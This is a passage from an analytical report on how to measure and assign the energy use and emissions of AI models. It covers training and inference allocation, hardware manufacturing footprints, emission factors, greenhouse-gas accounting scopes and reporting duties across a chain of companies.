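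The larger figure has some merit because the small model might not exist without the teacher. However, developers also avoid some experiments by reading competitors' papers, and nobody would assign a share of training energy to a paper. A developer that distils a model against the teacher's terms of use is also unlikely to disclose it. A workable rule would count the teacher's training energy in its provider's total and require the other developer to name the teacher and state how many tokens it used.

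### Open models and early retirement

The developer of an open-weight model often knows the training energy exactly but not how many answers the model gives. ETSI suggests looking at downloads, which can be counted. If people download the 50 GWh model a million times, each download's share is 50 kWh. But one company may download it once and generate 10 million answers, at 0.005 watt-hours of training energy each, while a student asks it a thousand questions, at 50 watt-hours each. An automated testing program may download it every night without using it to answer anyone.

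The figure can't be corrected for actual use, because the developer never learns what that use was. ETSI also notes that other people may keep developing versions of an open model after its original maintainers have stopped, so there may be no final year in which to correct it. Publishing the training total avoids these problems, and developers of open models are often the most willing to do so. ETSI treats their public training logs as a preferred source of data.

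The provider of a closed model knows how many answers the model produced and when it was retired, but must still decide what to do with any unassigned training energy. In the two-year example, spreading the energy over forecast use left 37.5 GWh unassigned when the provider retired the model. The provider might want to move this remainder to the model's successor, which would be reasonable if it had built the successor from the old model's parameters. But if each new model also fell short of its forecast, the provider could keep moving the remainder to the next one, and the 37.5 GWh might never appear in a published figure. If the provider had reported all 50 GWh when it trained the model, retiring it early would leave nothing to reassign.

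## Hardware manufacture and emissions, which an electricity figure leaves out

A provider or its host can meter the electricity used for training, but not the electricity used in the factories that made the chips. Analysts therefore need other data for manufacture, and they usually report the results in different units.

### Electricity, primary energy and emissions

A data centre's meters record the electricity used on site. Primary energy is the energy in the fuel, wind or sunlight before conversion, so it includes the heat that power stations lose. Greenhouse-gas emissions also depend on the grid, so running the same office printer causes different emissions in Paris and Warsaw.

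The results for a single chip can look very different in these units. Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2026) assessed an Nvidia A100 for ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, in *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle*. They assumed that the card trains models in France, running continuously at 400 watts for three years.

| Measure | Making the card | Running it | Manufacture's share of the life-cycle total |
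|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity on site | No figure | 10,512 kWh | – |
| Fossil and nuclear fuel | 1,680 MJ (470 kWh) | 120,000 MJ (33,300 kWh) | 1% |
| Greenhouse gases | 126 kg | 1,140 kg | 10% |
| Metals and minerals (antimony equivalent) | 6.05 g | 1.10 g | 85% |

Running the card uses three times as much primary energy as it does electricity, mainly because French nuclear plants turn only about a third of their heat into electricity. The antimony unit weights each material by its scarcity relative to the metal antimony.

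The 10 per cent share for greenhouse gases depends on how and where the card is used. If it were used for inference at the study's assumed average of 125 watts, manufacture would account for about 25 per cent. If it were used to train models in Poland, at ITU's round figure of 0.8 kg per kWh, manufacture would account for less than 2 per cent.

Reporting manufacture in kilowatt-hours is awkward because chip factories burn gas as well as buying electricity, and the mines and smelters that supply them use diesel and coal. An analyst could convert all of this to primary energy, but adding 470 kWh of fuel to 10,512 kWh of electricity would mix two different quantities. Some of the environmental damage also does not come from energy use. Chip factories use fluorinated gases that warm the climate if they escape, and mining depletes scarce metals. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider,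 Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chipmaker TSMC attributes only about half of its emissions to the energy it buys.

L.1801, the standard for AI systems, doesn't require analysts to calculate the energy used to manufacture hardware. ETSI lets them collect supply-chain data either as energy or directly as environmental impact, and makes climate change the only mandatory impact category.

### From a machine to an answer

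To assign embodied impact to an answer, analysts spread the machine's footprint over its working life:

embodied impact per answer = machine's footprint × machine time for the answer / total machine time over its service life.

Google's TPU v6e chip has embodied emissions of 692 kg, including its share of the host computer and the building. A machine with eight of these chips has 5,536 kg. Over six years that comes to 105 grams an hour. If the machine gives 9,000 answers an hour, like the one in the metering example, each answer gets 0.012 grams. The result depends heavily on two assumptions:

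| Service life | 9,000 answers an hour | 4,500 answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.012 g | 0.023 g |
| 4 years | 0.018 g | 0.035 g |
| 3 years | 0.023 g | 0.047 g |
| 2 years | 0.035 g | 0.070 g |

All of these lifetimes are within the range that people in the industry consider realistic. Schneider and colleagues assume six years. Lees-Perasso and colleagues found no good data on AI chips. Operators told them two to four years, and they chose three. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* defaults to four years at half use for the largest cloud companies. Overestimating the lifetime lowers the figure, as overestimating a model's use does. If a host assumes six years but scraps its machines after four, a third of their footprint is never assigned to any answer.

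Analysts also have to treat idle hours consistently. Making, transporting and disposing of the A100 causes 142 kg of emissions, or 5.4 grams for each hour of its three-year life. Lees-Perasso and colleagues divide by active hours only, which assigns the whole footprint to useful work. At 65 per cent use, this gives 8.3 grams per active hour, though their report gives both 65 and 100 per cent use for the same training scenario. Either rate works if the analyst multiplies it by the matching kind of hours. Multiplying 5.4 grams by active hours alone would omit 35 per cent of the footprint.

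Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard, as Google does, count all the emissions from making a machine in the year they buy it, rather than spreading them over time. Schneider and colleagues give this as the main reason hardware made up about 32 per cent of Google's reported emissions in 2023, compared with about 25 per cent in their life-cycle study. A company's yearly accounts will therefore show higher hardware emissions than a life-cycle assessment while it is growing fast, and lower ones if it stops buying machines.

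### What the hardware studies found

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Google, studied five of its chips from raw materials to disposal. For manufacture, they combined a model of chip factories with confidential details such as chip sizes and the share of chips that are defective. For operation, they measured the power used by machines in Google's data centres and assumed it would stay the same for six years. They included cooling and building construction but left out racks, network equipment and separate storage.

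| Chip | First used | Embodied (kg) | Six years of electricity, at grid average (kg) | Embodied share | Embodied grams per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4i | 2020 | 386 | 3,137 | 11% | 114 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 402 | 3,104 | 11% | 103 |
| TPU v6e | 2024 | 692 | 5,759 | 11% | 38 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 693 | 6,187 | 10% | 79 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 1,101 | 11,532 | 9% | 58 |

A v6e chip has 1.8 times the embodied emissions of a v4i but only a third as many per operation, because it performs many more operations. Much of the increase comes from memory. The v6e's host computer has three times as much memory as the v5e's, and memory accounts on average for about 38 per cent of manufacturing emissions across the five chips.

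For Nvidia's H100, there are two competing figures. Nvidia's own product footprint gives 1,312 kg for a board with eight cards, or 164 kg per card. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated 225 kg from the size of the chip and the amount of memory. The totals are fairly close, but the parts are not:

| Part of one H100 card | Nvidia (kg) | Morand and colleagues (kg) |
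|---|---|---|
| Memory | 68 | 176 |
| Processor | 42 | 16 |
| Everything else | 53 | 33 |

The two estimates agree partly because their differences cancel out. Morand and colleagues assume that memory chips store as much per unit area as the average chip did in 2015–2021, which probably makes the memory figure too high. They use data from an older Intel manufacturing process for the processor, which probably makes that figure too low. They give no estimate for Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 because they could not find the chip sizes.

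Lees-Perasso and colleagues took the A100 apart, ground it up and dissolved it to measure the metals inside. These extra measurements changed the carbon estimate by less than 2 per cent, but changed some other results, notably for minerals, by up to 33 per cent. Published data therefore seem good enough for a rough carbon figure, but less so for metals. The English edition of ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* gives a carbon range of 60 to 150 kg for the eight cards in the study.

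The bigger uncertainty is how much other equipment to count with each chip. ADEME's figures cover the card alone. *Green500* (2026) puts the embodied emissions of Kuma, a research cluster, at 387.2 tonnes, counting its servers, network, storage and spare parts. At the paper's rate of 23 grams per GPU-hour, six years of constant use comes to about 1,210 kg for each H100, more than seven times Nvidia's figure for the card. The paper puts embodied emissions at 10 to 60 per cent of those from electricity, but dividing 23 grams by its range of 40 to 500 grams per GPU-hour for electricity gives 5 to 58 per cent.

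In Google's study, total embodied emissions are about twice those of the chip alone. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* estimates that servers, racks, networks and buildings add only 25 to 40 per cent. Its default of 0.017 kg per million tokens seems to leave out even this addition, because it equals Nvidia's figure of 164 kg per card divided by the 9.6 billion tokens a card is assumed to process in four years.

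*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, reports at least a twofold uncertainty for the H100 and B200, because one database's figure for the board is about twice another's. It also gives 58 grams of antimony equivalent for an H100 with its share of a server, about ten times what Morand and colleagues find for a card. Most of this gap arises because about three quarters of the 58 grams represents fossil fuel, which Morand and colleagues leave out of their indicator. A law that required disclosure of "resource depletion" would have to specify whether fuel counts.

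### Mistral's assessment of Mistral Large 2

The French company Mistral AI has published the most complete assessment by an AI developer of one of its own models, the language model Mistral Large 2. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with ADEME's support, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The field is small. Hubblo also worked on ADEME's study of graphics cards, and the Kuma figures come from Resilio's database.

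The analysis in Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (22 July 2025) covers training, inference, cooling and hardware manufacture, but not users' devices. The analysts followed ISO 14040 and 14044, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's product standard, and a French method for "frugal AI".

| Impact | Total, as of January 2025 | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 g |
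| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 mL |
| Metals and minerals (antimony equivalent) | 660 kg | 0.16 mg |

The scope of the totals is unclear. Mistral AI describes them both as the footprint of training and as the impacts "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* takes them to include both training and 18 months of operation. That is a natural reading, although Mistral released the model only in July 2024.

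At 0.16 mg per answer, the 660 kg for metals and minerals covers at most 4.1 billion answers, even if training had needed none. At 1.14 grams each, those answers would cause 4,700 tonnes of emissions, or 23 per cent of the total. So if the per-answer figures held throughout, at least three quarters of the emissions came from something other than answering questions, presumably mostly training.

Mistral AI published no energy figure, but the analysts must have had measured or estimated electricity data to calculate the emissions.

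The published numbers are not enough to calculate how much electricity an answer uses. If all of the 1.14 grams came from electricity, an answer would take 23 watt-hours using ITU's round figure for the carbon intensity of France's grid, and 1.4 using its figure for Poland's. On either grid, the true amount must be lower, because part of the 1.14 grams comes from making hardware. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls the hardware part significant and electricity the main source, but gives no percentages.

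The analysts had to approximate the impact of manufacturing the GPUs because no reliable inventory existed. ADEME's study, published seven months later, provides some of the missing data. Carbone 4 also called for Nvidia and other companies in the supply chain to be more open.

Mistral AI suggests that governments could require disclosure of both the total impact of training a model and the impact of an additional answer. These figures would be useful, but if they were given only in grams of carbon dioxide, a provider that moved its servers from Poland to France would appear 94 per cent more efficient.

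### Two emission factors for the same electricity

An emission factor converts kilowatt-hours into emissions, and companies can choose between two kinds. A location-based factor is the average for the grid where the machines run. A market-based factor credits the company for clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if the power went to somebody else's machines. In 2024, Google's location-based factor was 345 grams per kWh. Its purchases of carbon-free energy reduced this by 251 grams, leaving a market-based factor of 94.

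Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the median Gemini prompt's 0.24 watt-hours by an emissions factor of 94 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which gave 0.023 grams. They added 0.010 grams for hardware and Google's direct emissions, and published a rounded total of 0.03 grams. The table repeats this calculation with other emissions factors. The hourly factor, from Schneider and colleagues, counts clean electricity only if it was produced at the same time and in the same region as Google's power use.

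| Factor | Grams per kWh | Electricity (g per prompt) | With 0.010 g added | Share of the added part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 31% |
| Location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 11% |
| Market-based, 2023 | 135 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 24% |
| Hourly matching, 2023 | 212 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 16% |
| Location-based, 2023 | 366 | 0.088 | 0.098 | 10% |

The same prompt on the same machines can thus have a footprint of 0.03 or 0.09 grams, and hardware can look like a minor item or nearly a third of the total. This also affects comparisons between companies. Mistral used location-based factors, and its 1.14 grams are about 35 times Google's published result. Against Google's location-based result, the ratio falls to 12. (What remains may reflect different models, answer lengths and boundaries, or Google's use of a median.)

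Emissions and energy use can also fall at different rates. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold in a year, while energy fell 33-fold. Part of the difference comes from the market-based emissions factor, which fell by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while the location-based factor fell by only 6 per cent.

L.1801 recommends market-based data where a company has them, and location-based data otherwise. ETSI's reason is accuracy, and the argument has some force. A location-based figure treats a provider that pays for a new wind farm the same as a competitor in the same city that buys ordinary power. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* adds that market-based figures give suppliers an incentive to buy clean electricity.

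Current rules let a company match its electricity use with renewable energy certificates over a whole year and across a whole continent, so certificates from a Californian solar farm in June can offset a data centre's use in Ohio on a January night. Schneider and colleagues cite research which finds that matching by hour and region does more to clean up the grid. Carbone 4 writes that the current rules do little to speed up decarbonisation.

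*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3.3, an open model: 11,390 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. A reader who saw only the zero would not know that training took 7 million GPU-hours. A provider could also assign all its clean electricity to one well-known chatbot and leave the dirtier power to products that get less scrutiny.

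Location-based figures are clearly better for comparing models because they follow electricity use more closely, though moving to a cleaner grid still lowers them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends publishing both location-based and market-based figures, along with electricity use. This would have prevented most of the confusion described here, and it would take little extra work for a company that already calculates one of them.

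### Power plants beside data centres

Both methods become harder to apply when a data centre has its own power plant. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, about 30 per cent of planned data-centre capacity in the United States is set to have generation on site, nearly three quarters of it fuelled by natural gas. Grid averages do not include these plants. If another company owns the plant, there is also no settled way of assigning its emissions to the data centre's customers.

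Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts, of which 70 come from its own gas plant. It uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, but the meter at the grid connection records only 263. A law that counted only purchased electricity would miss the other 613. Meters at the servers would record all of it, which is another reason to prefer them.

An emissions estimate based on the grid average would also be wrong. At the US average of 341 grams per kWh, the site would cause about 300,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Sustainable AI Group's dashboard uses a default of 640 grams per kWh for on-site gas generation. Applying that rate to the gas plant's electricity and the grid average to the rest gives about 480,000 tonnes.

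The plant also makes the word "energy" ambiguous. If it turns 40 per cent of the gas's energy into electricity, it burns 1,530 gigawatt-hours of gas to produce 613 of electricity. An operator that counted fuel plus purchased power would report about 1,800 gigawatt-hours, twice the site's electricity use. The EU AI Act refers only to "energy consumption", which could mean either figure. A law should require operators to report electricity use, wherever the electricity was generated, and to list fuel burned on site separately.

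### Whether an energy law should cover manufacture and emissions

On Google's figures, an electricity figure would lead to the right decision about replacing v5e chips with v6e chips, at least for the climate. The main argument for including manufacture is that an electricity figure rewards providers for replacing machines early, but in this case the replacement also reduces total emissions. A v6e uses 0.86 kWh for work that takes a v5e 2.16 kWh, which saves nearly 4,000 kWh a year at the v6e's usual workload. Making and transporting the new chip, with its share of the host computer, causes 583 kg of emissions. The electricity savings make up for this in about five months at Google's location-based emissions factor for 2023, and in about 13 months at the market-based factor.

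On a very clean grid, the new chip might be out of date before it makes up for the emissions from its manufacture. Google's cleanest regions, where carbon-free sources cover more than 90 per cent of demand hour by hour, had an emissions factor of 31 grams in 2023. There the chip would take almost five years to make up for its manufacture. An energy disclosure will therefore become a worse guide to climate impact as grids get cleaner, and it is already a poor guide to the use of metals.

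That is a good reason to publish manufacturing data, but a poor reason to make AI providers calculate it. Mistral commissioned specialists and still had to approximate. If a provider added an estimate with a twofold uncertainty to its metered electricity, the total would be less reliable, and the provider could lower it by assuming a longer service life for the hardware. Chip makers know far more about manufacturing. Schneider and colleagues point out that Google could publish its chips' manufacturing emissions without revealing confidential design details, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for other makers to withhold theirs.

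Emissions from electricity are easier to calculate than those from hardware manufacture, and customers who have to report their own footprint want the figures. But if a provider publishes only grams, nobody else can recalculate them with a different emissions factor. If it publishes its electricity use for each grid region and month, anyone can apply the factor they prefer. Providers would object that this reveals where and when they train their models. Monthly totals for a whole region reveal much less than hourly data for a building, though they are too coarse for matching electricity use to clean generation hour by hour. A company that wants credit for wind power could list its contracts separately.

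For hardware, the equivalent data are the type of chip and the hours of use. The EU's Code of Practice form already includes days of use for each type. Its sample entry lists 200,000 days on H100 chips, or 4.8 million hours. At *Green500*'s rate, which assumes a six-year life, those hours account for 110 tonnes of manufacturing emissions. A reader who thinks three years is more realistic can double that figure. At 700 watts, the chips would use 3,360 MWh, emitting about 1,150 tonnes at the US average and 170 at ITU's figure for France. Manufacture would add about 10 per cent to the first figure and 65 per cent to the second.

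## Which company reports which part

An AI provider can list its chips and their hours of use only if it knows which machines ran its model. When it rents those machines, the hosting company has the records. Existing rules divide responsibility for emissions among companies, but they produce totals for each company rather than for each model.

### One kilowatt-hour in four inventories

Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its value chain. Scope 3 has 15 categories, and a company that buys AI answers reports the resulting emissions under Category 1, purchased goods and services.

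Suppose a gas power station emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide to generate one kilowatt-hour for a cloud host. The power company reports the 0.4 kg in Scope 1 and the host reports it in Scope 2. An AI provider that rents the host's server reports it in Scope 3, and so does an insurer that buys the provider's answers. The four inventories add up to 1.6 kg.

This overlap is deliberate. The power company can change its fuel, the host its cooling, the provider its model and the insurer the number of questions it asks, so each has a reason to track the same emissions. Llopis-Garcia says value-chain accounting is intended to include a supplier's Scope 1 and 2 emissions in a customer's Category 1. The Protocol's definition of double counting, reprinted in Deloitte's *Appendix B — Glossary of Selected Terms*, covers companies that claim the same emissions in the same scope. Companies can avoid this in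 Scopes 1 and 2 but not in Scope 3, where the provider and the insurer both report the same kilowatt-hour. Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* traces the problem to life-cycle assessment, where every product's footprint includes its whole supply chain. Adding a car's footprint to that of its steel therefore counts the steel twice. A glossary from the vendor Keslio summarises the Protocol's rule that the overlap is acceptable within each company's report, but that nobody should add Scope 3 totals across companies to estimate a region's emissions.

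Even Scope 2 figures can count the same electricity twice or leave some out. A company may consolidate its emissions either by its share of ownership or by control, according to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026). Suppose a cloud company owns 60 per cent of a data centre and controls it, an AI provider owns the other 40 per cent, and the site uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year. If the cloud company reports by control and the provider by ownership, they report 140 gigawatt-hours between them. If they swap methods, they report 60.

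A regulator that wants to know a model's total energy use should therefore count each kilowatt-hour once, at the meter, rather than add up company inventories.

### Software Carbon Intensity for AI

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body whose steering members include Google, Microsoft and Siemens, divides responsibility by stage of the life cycle. Its method for AI extends a general one for software, which became an international standard in March 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024). The formula is

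SCI = (E × I + M) / R,

where E is the electricity the software uses, I the emissions per kilowatt-hour, M the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and R the number of functional units, such as requests. If a service uses 100 kWh at 300 grams each, has a hardware share of 2,000 grams and answers 50,000 requests, its score is 0.64 grams per request.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* says that energy use (E) should include the electricity of all reserved hardware, even when it is idle. Embodied emissions (M) depend on how much of the machine's lifetime and resources the software reserves. Contracts for clean electricity, certificates and offsets don't count, so a company can improve its score only by using less electricity, less hardware or a cleaner supply. L.1801 does the opposite and gives priority to market-based data.

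The specification leaves other choices open. The variable I can be the grid's average rate or a marginal rate, which estimates the effect of extra demand. The boundary must include supporting systems that "significantly contribute" to the software's operation, and the specification lists model training and users' devices among the systems that may qualify.

Software Carbon Intensity for AI (SCI for AI) narrows some of these choices. The Green Software Foundation ratified it in December 2025, after workshops with more than 20 organisations, according to the foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*. Only the parent method is an ISO standard so far. The foundation planned to submit the AI extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, but that summer it still described the submission as a step for later in the year.

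The extension has two separate scores, which Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) describes in most detail:

| | Provider score | Consumer score |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle stages | Inception, design, development, deployment, retirement | Operation and monitoring |
| Main activities | Collecting and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, training, evaluation, optimisation, integration and testing | Inference, scaling, monitoring, storage, user interface, connections to tools and other services |
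| Unit for a language model | One floating-point operation, one training token or one parameter | One token |
| Unit for an agent | The same three | One run of a workflow |

The names are a little misleading, because the Green Software Foundation wants providers to measure and disclose both scores (*SCI for AI Specification Ratified*). It also advises deployers to use the consumer boundary for their own reports and to ask their suppliers for scores.

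The units for the provider score can reward waste. Suppose one model has 400 billion parameters and takes 8,400 MWh to train, while another has 800 billion and takes 12,600 MWh. The second uses 25 per cent less energy per parameter but 50 per cent more in total, and it may perform no better. The other two units have the same problem, since a developer can lower its score by performing more operations or training on more text.

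The two scores also can't be added. The parent standard allows addition only when both use the same functional unit, and converting a score per parameter into one per token requires forecasting how many tokens the model will produce. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) had proposed treating training emissions like embodied hardware emissions, with a clear rule for spreading them over later use. A separate provider score avoids that forecast but leaves buyers without a single total.

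### What a company can influence

The foundation drew the two boundaries to match each party's ability to reduce emissions. Life-cycle assessment instead counts everything the product needs, regardless of who controls it.

It is sensible for each company to report the energy use it can influence. A company that deploys a chatbot can shorten its prompts, choose a smaller model or switch to a host with a cleaner grid, but it can't change a training run that ended last year. Suppose it cuts its inference energy from 100 MWh to 80 MWh. If its figure also included 60 MWh as a share of training, the reported reduction would be 12.5 per cent instead of 20 per cent, and a new forecast by the provider could raise that share enough to cancel the reduction.

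But a company also influences energy use that it doesn't meter. A deployer chooses between models, and a score for inference alone can mislead it. Suppose one model uses 0.2 watt-hours per answer and another uses 0.3, but each answer's share of training energy is 0.3 watt-hours for the first model and 0.05 for the second. The first model has the better inference score, although its life-cycle total is 0.5 watt-hours per answer and the second's is 0.35.

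The two principles, influence and life cycle, mostly conflict when a law requires only one of the scores. A law can use both if the life cycle determines which activities must be reported and influence determines who reports each one.

Agents are harder to account for because two companies can affect each other's energy use. The Green Software Foundation gives the example of two AI voice agents talking to each other to book a restaurant table, when a direct connection between the booking systems would do. If the restaurant's agent gives long replies, the customer's agent has more to process. The foundation's 2025 report said accountability in such chains was only beginning to be explored.

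### Two methods for companies that buy AI

Customers will soon have a legal reason to want these data. According to Llopis-Garcia, the EU's revised sustainability reporting standards ask large companies, from 2027 and where applicable, to list emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services as a sub-category of Category 1. Two proposals from 2026 describe how to calculate the part of these emissions that comes from AI when the provider discloses nothing.

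| | *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (August) | Llopis-Garcia (June, since revised) |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Accelerators, rest of the server, idle capacity, building overhead, hardware manufacture | The same, plus data-centre construction and final training runs |
| Separate line | Training | All model development, including final runs |
| Left out | Users' devices | Users' devices, outside networks, storage, hardware disposal |
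| Weakest data | Spending | Tier 1: spending |
| Better data | Token counts | Tier 2b: tokens estimated from messages or user licences; Tier 2a: counted tokens |
| Best data | Provider's own figures per token | Tier 3: supplier's own carbon report |

Llopis-Garcia's boundary is "cradle-to-gate", covering everything until the customer receives the service. It includes only activities that contribute at least 1 per cent of a medium-sized model's inference footprint. Data-centre construction is included at 1.3 per cent, and outside networks are excluded because they contribute 0.43 per cent or less. Llopis-Garcia acknowledges setting the threshold after estimating these contributions. That did little harm here, but a company legally required to report could choose its threshold the same way to exclude whatever it liked.

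The best tier is nearly empty in both methods. Google publishes a figure per prompt, but customers can't link it to their own traffic, model or region.

Spending is the easiest figure to find and the least informative. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* applies an average for data processing and hosting, 0.134 kg of emissions per dollar. For a hypothetical finance company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, this gives 13.4 tonnes. Using token counts and a regional grid factor instead gives 5.4 tonnes. Llopis-Garcia finds that spending-based figures are 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as physical estimates. Spending-based figures would also halve for the same usage if the provider halved its prices.

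For token counts, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes these defaults:

| Default | Largest cloud companies | Unknown provider |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per 1,000 input tokens | 0.32 Wh | 0.70 Wh |
| Energy per 1,000 output tokens | 0.96 Wh | 2.1 Wh |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Hardware manufacture, per million tokens | 0.017 kg | 0.025 kg |
| Training, per million tokens | 0.1 kg | 0.5 kg |

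Llopis-Garcia instead sorts models into three sizes and starts from measurements of accelerators running open models. The method multiplies these measurements by 1.5 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.1 for idle machines and by a PUE of 1.2. An input token counts as 0.30 of an output token, or 0.05 if it comes from a cache. The method assumes the largest size if the customer doesn't know the model, and the world-average grid if the customer doesn't know the region.

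The finance company sends 13.2 billion input tokens a year and receives 4.4 billion output tokens. Applying each set of defaults to these counts, with no cached input, gives very different amounts of electricity:

| Defaults | Electricity (kWh a year) |
|---|---|
| Llopis-Garcia, medium-sized model | 1,470 |
| Llopis-Garcia, largest models | 5,480 |
| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, largest cloud companies | 9,290 |
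| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, unknown provider | 28,800 |

The highest figure is almost 20 times the lowest, and there are reasons to doubt both. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives its lower defaults from Google's 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt and an assumed length of 500 tokens. Google's figure already includes building overhead, so multiplying by PUE counts the overhead twice. Llopis-Garcia assumes that providers run their servers at the most efficient setting that still responds quickly, and thinks the value for medium-sized models is more likely too low than too high. Published estimates that could describe such models are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high. Llopis-Garcia has not tested the method against metered electricity, so one meter reading from a provider would help more than further work on the defaults.

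Products sold by user licence require further guesswork, because the customer may not see token counts. Llopis-Garcia assumes that each active user sends 30 messages a month, then multiplies the estimated output by about 2.2 to allow for reasoning, assuming that 5 per cent of conversations use it and that it makes answers 25 times as long. The 5 per cent figure dates from early 2025, before reasoning became the default in major chat products.

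Defaults also affect whether providers disclose anything. If customers have to use a high value when a provider publishes nothing, every provider that does better than that value has a reason to publish. If the default is an average, providers that do worse than average have a reason to withhold their figures. For example, a provider on a coal-heavy grid benefits if its customers don't know the region and use the world average.

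### One model and five companies

In this invented case, Lumen develops a language model and trains it on servers rented from North Cloud. South Cloud sells access to the finished model. Tailor uses South Cloud's servers to fine-tune a copy for insurance claims, and Deskhand sells insurers an agent built on Tailor's version. The agent's tools run on Deskhand's own machines. The electricity figures cover one year and include building overhead.

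| Activity | MWh | Who has the meter reading | Who else might report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Lumen's model | 24,000 | North Cloud | Lumen |
| Answers from Lumen's model | 40,000 | South Cloud | Lumen |
| Fine-tuning Tailor's version | 100 | South Cloud | Tailor |
| Answers from Tailor's version | 6,000 | South Cloud | Lumen, Tailor, Deskhand |
| Reserve servers | 3,000 | South Cloud | Nobody |
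| The agent's tools | 2,000 | Deskhand | Nobody |
| **Total** | **75,100** | | |

If each company reported every activity beside its name, Lumen would report 70,000 MWh, South Cloud 49,100, North Cloud 24,000, Deskhand 8,000 and Tailor 6,100. Each figure would fairly describe that company's part in the chain, but the total would be 157,200 MWh, more than twice the electricity used. The 6,000 MWh for answers from Tailor's version would be counted four times.

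The opposite problem arises if only Lumen reports, using its own records. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out that when customers buy a model through a cloud company, the model's developer cannot see the traffic. Lumen might then leave out all 46,000 MWh of inference. Its invoices from North Cloud may list chip hours but not electricity.

There are other, smaller gaps. South Cloud's reserve servers don't belong to any one model, and Deskhand's tools don't run on any provider's machines. Neither of the two corporate methods would cover the fine-tuning, because Llopis-Garcia excludes customers' fine-tuning jobs and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* excludes the training of a company's own models. Omitting the 100 MWh hardly matters here, but a law that copied the exclusion would also miss a company that spent months retraining somebody else's model.

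To close the gaps, the companies would have to pass on roughly the following:

| From | To | Data |
|---|---|---|
| North Cloud | Lumen | Monthly electricity of the rented servers, PUE, share of any reserve |
| South Cloud | Lumen | Electricity and token counts for the original model and for versions built on it, share of the reserve |
| South Cloud | Tailor | Electricity for fine-tuning and for serving Tailor's version |
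| Lumen | Tailor | A fixed identifier for the original model and its training total |
| Tailor | Deskhand | Both models' identifiers, training totals, energy per million input and output tokens |
| Deskhand | Insurers | The same model data, plus the electricity its tools use |

The identifier is as important as the readings because it lets a regulator see that Lumen, Tailor and Deskhand are all describing the same 6,000 MWh, and count it once. It also tells Deskhand's customers that Lumen's model is involved, which they might not otherwise learn.

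### Who should have the duty

A law could make Lumen responsible for reporting everything. The regulator would then have only one company to question, and this would work well for a provider such as Google that runs most of its own machines. Lumen also has some power to get readings from other companies, because North Cloud would not want to lose a customer that uses 24,000 MWh a year, but Tailor has almost no such power. If a host refuses, the provider can say that it lacks the data, as the EU's Code of Practice already allows.

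The regulator could instead make each operator report the electricity its own machines use. North Cloud would report 24,000 MWh, South Cloud 49,100 and Deskhand 2,000. These add up to 75,100, with no gaps or double counting. But North Cloud only knows that it rented servers to Lumen, not whether those servers trained one model or ten, so the regulator would have a correct national total but no figure for the model. North Cloud may also be in another country, where the law doesn't apply.

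The third approach is a chain of data, in which hosts must supply readings to their customers and the provider combines them. Each task goes to the company that can do it, since hosts read the meters and providers know which job ran on which machine. The main drawback is that the law has to cover more companies. To reach foreign hosts, the law could require any provider that sells in the country to secure the readings by contract. Lumen would then need North Cloud's agreement to supply them before starting a training run.

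Voluntary standards can't create this duty. The parent SCI specification strongly advises users to request data from their suppliers, but suppliers are free to ignore those requests. Four companies ran into this problem when they tested SCI for AI in the summer of 2026, according to Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp*. One ran its software on someone else's hardware. It knew how much data passed through the system but not how much electricity the machines used, and it was unclear whether the software provider or the hardware owner should supply the electricity figure.

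The chain seems the best of the three approaches for a model-level disclosure. The operators' totals would still be useful as a check, because the readings South Cloud passes on should never exceed its total electricity use.

### Models that strangers run

If Lumen publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, it can still report the training, but it has no contract through which to get energy figures from most of the people who run the model, and it may not know they exist. This isn't a big problem for company inventories, because an organisation that runs the model on its own machines reports the electricity in its own Scope 2, but nobody adds up those inventories by model.

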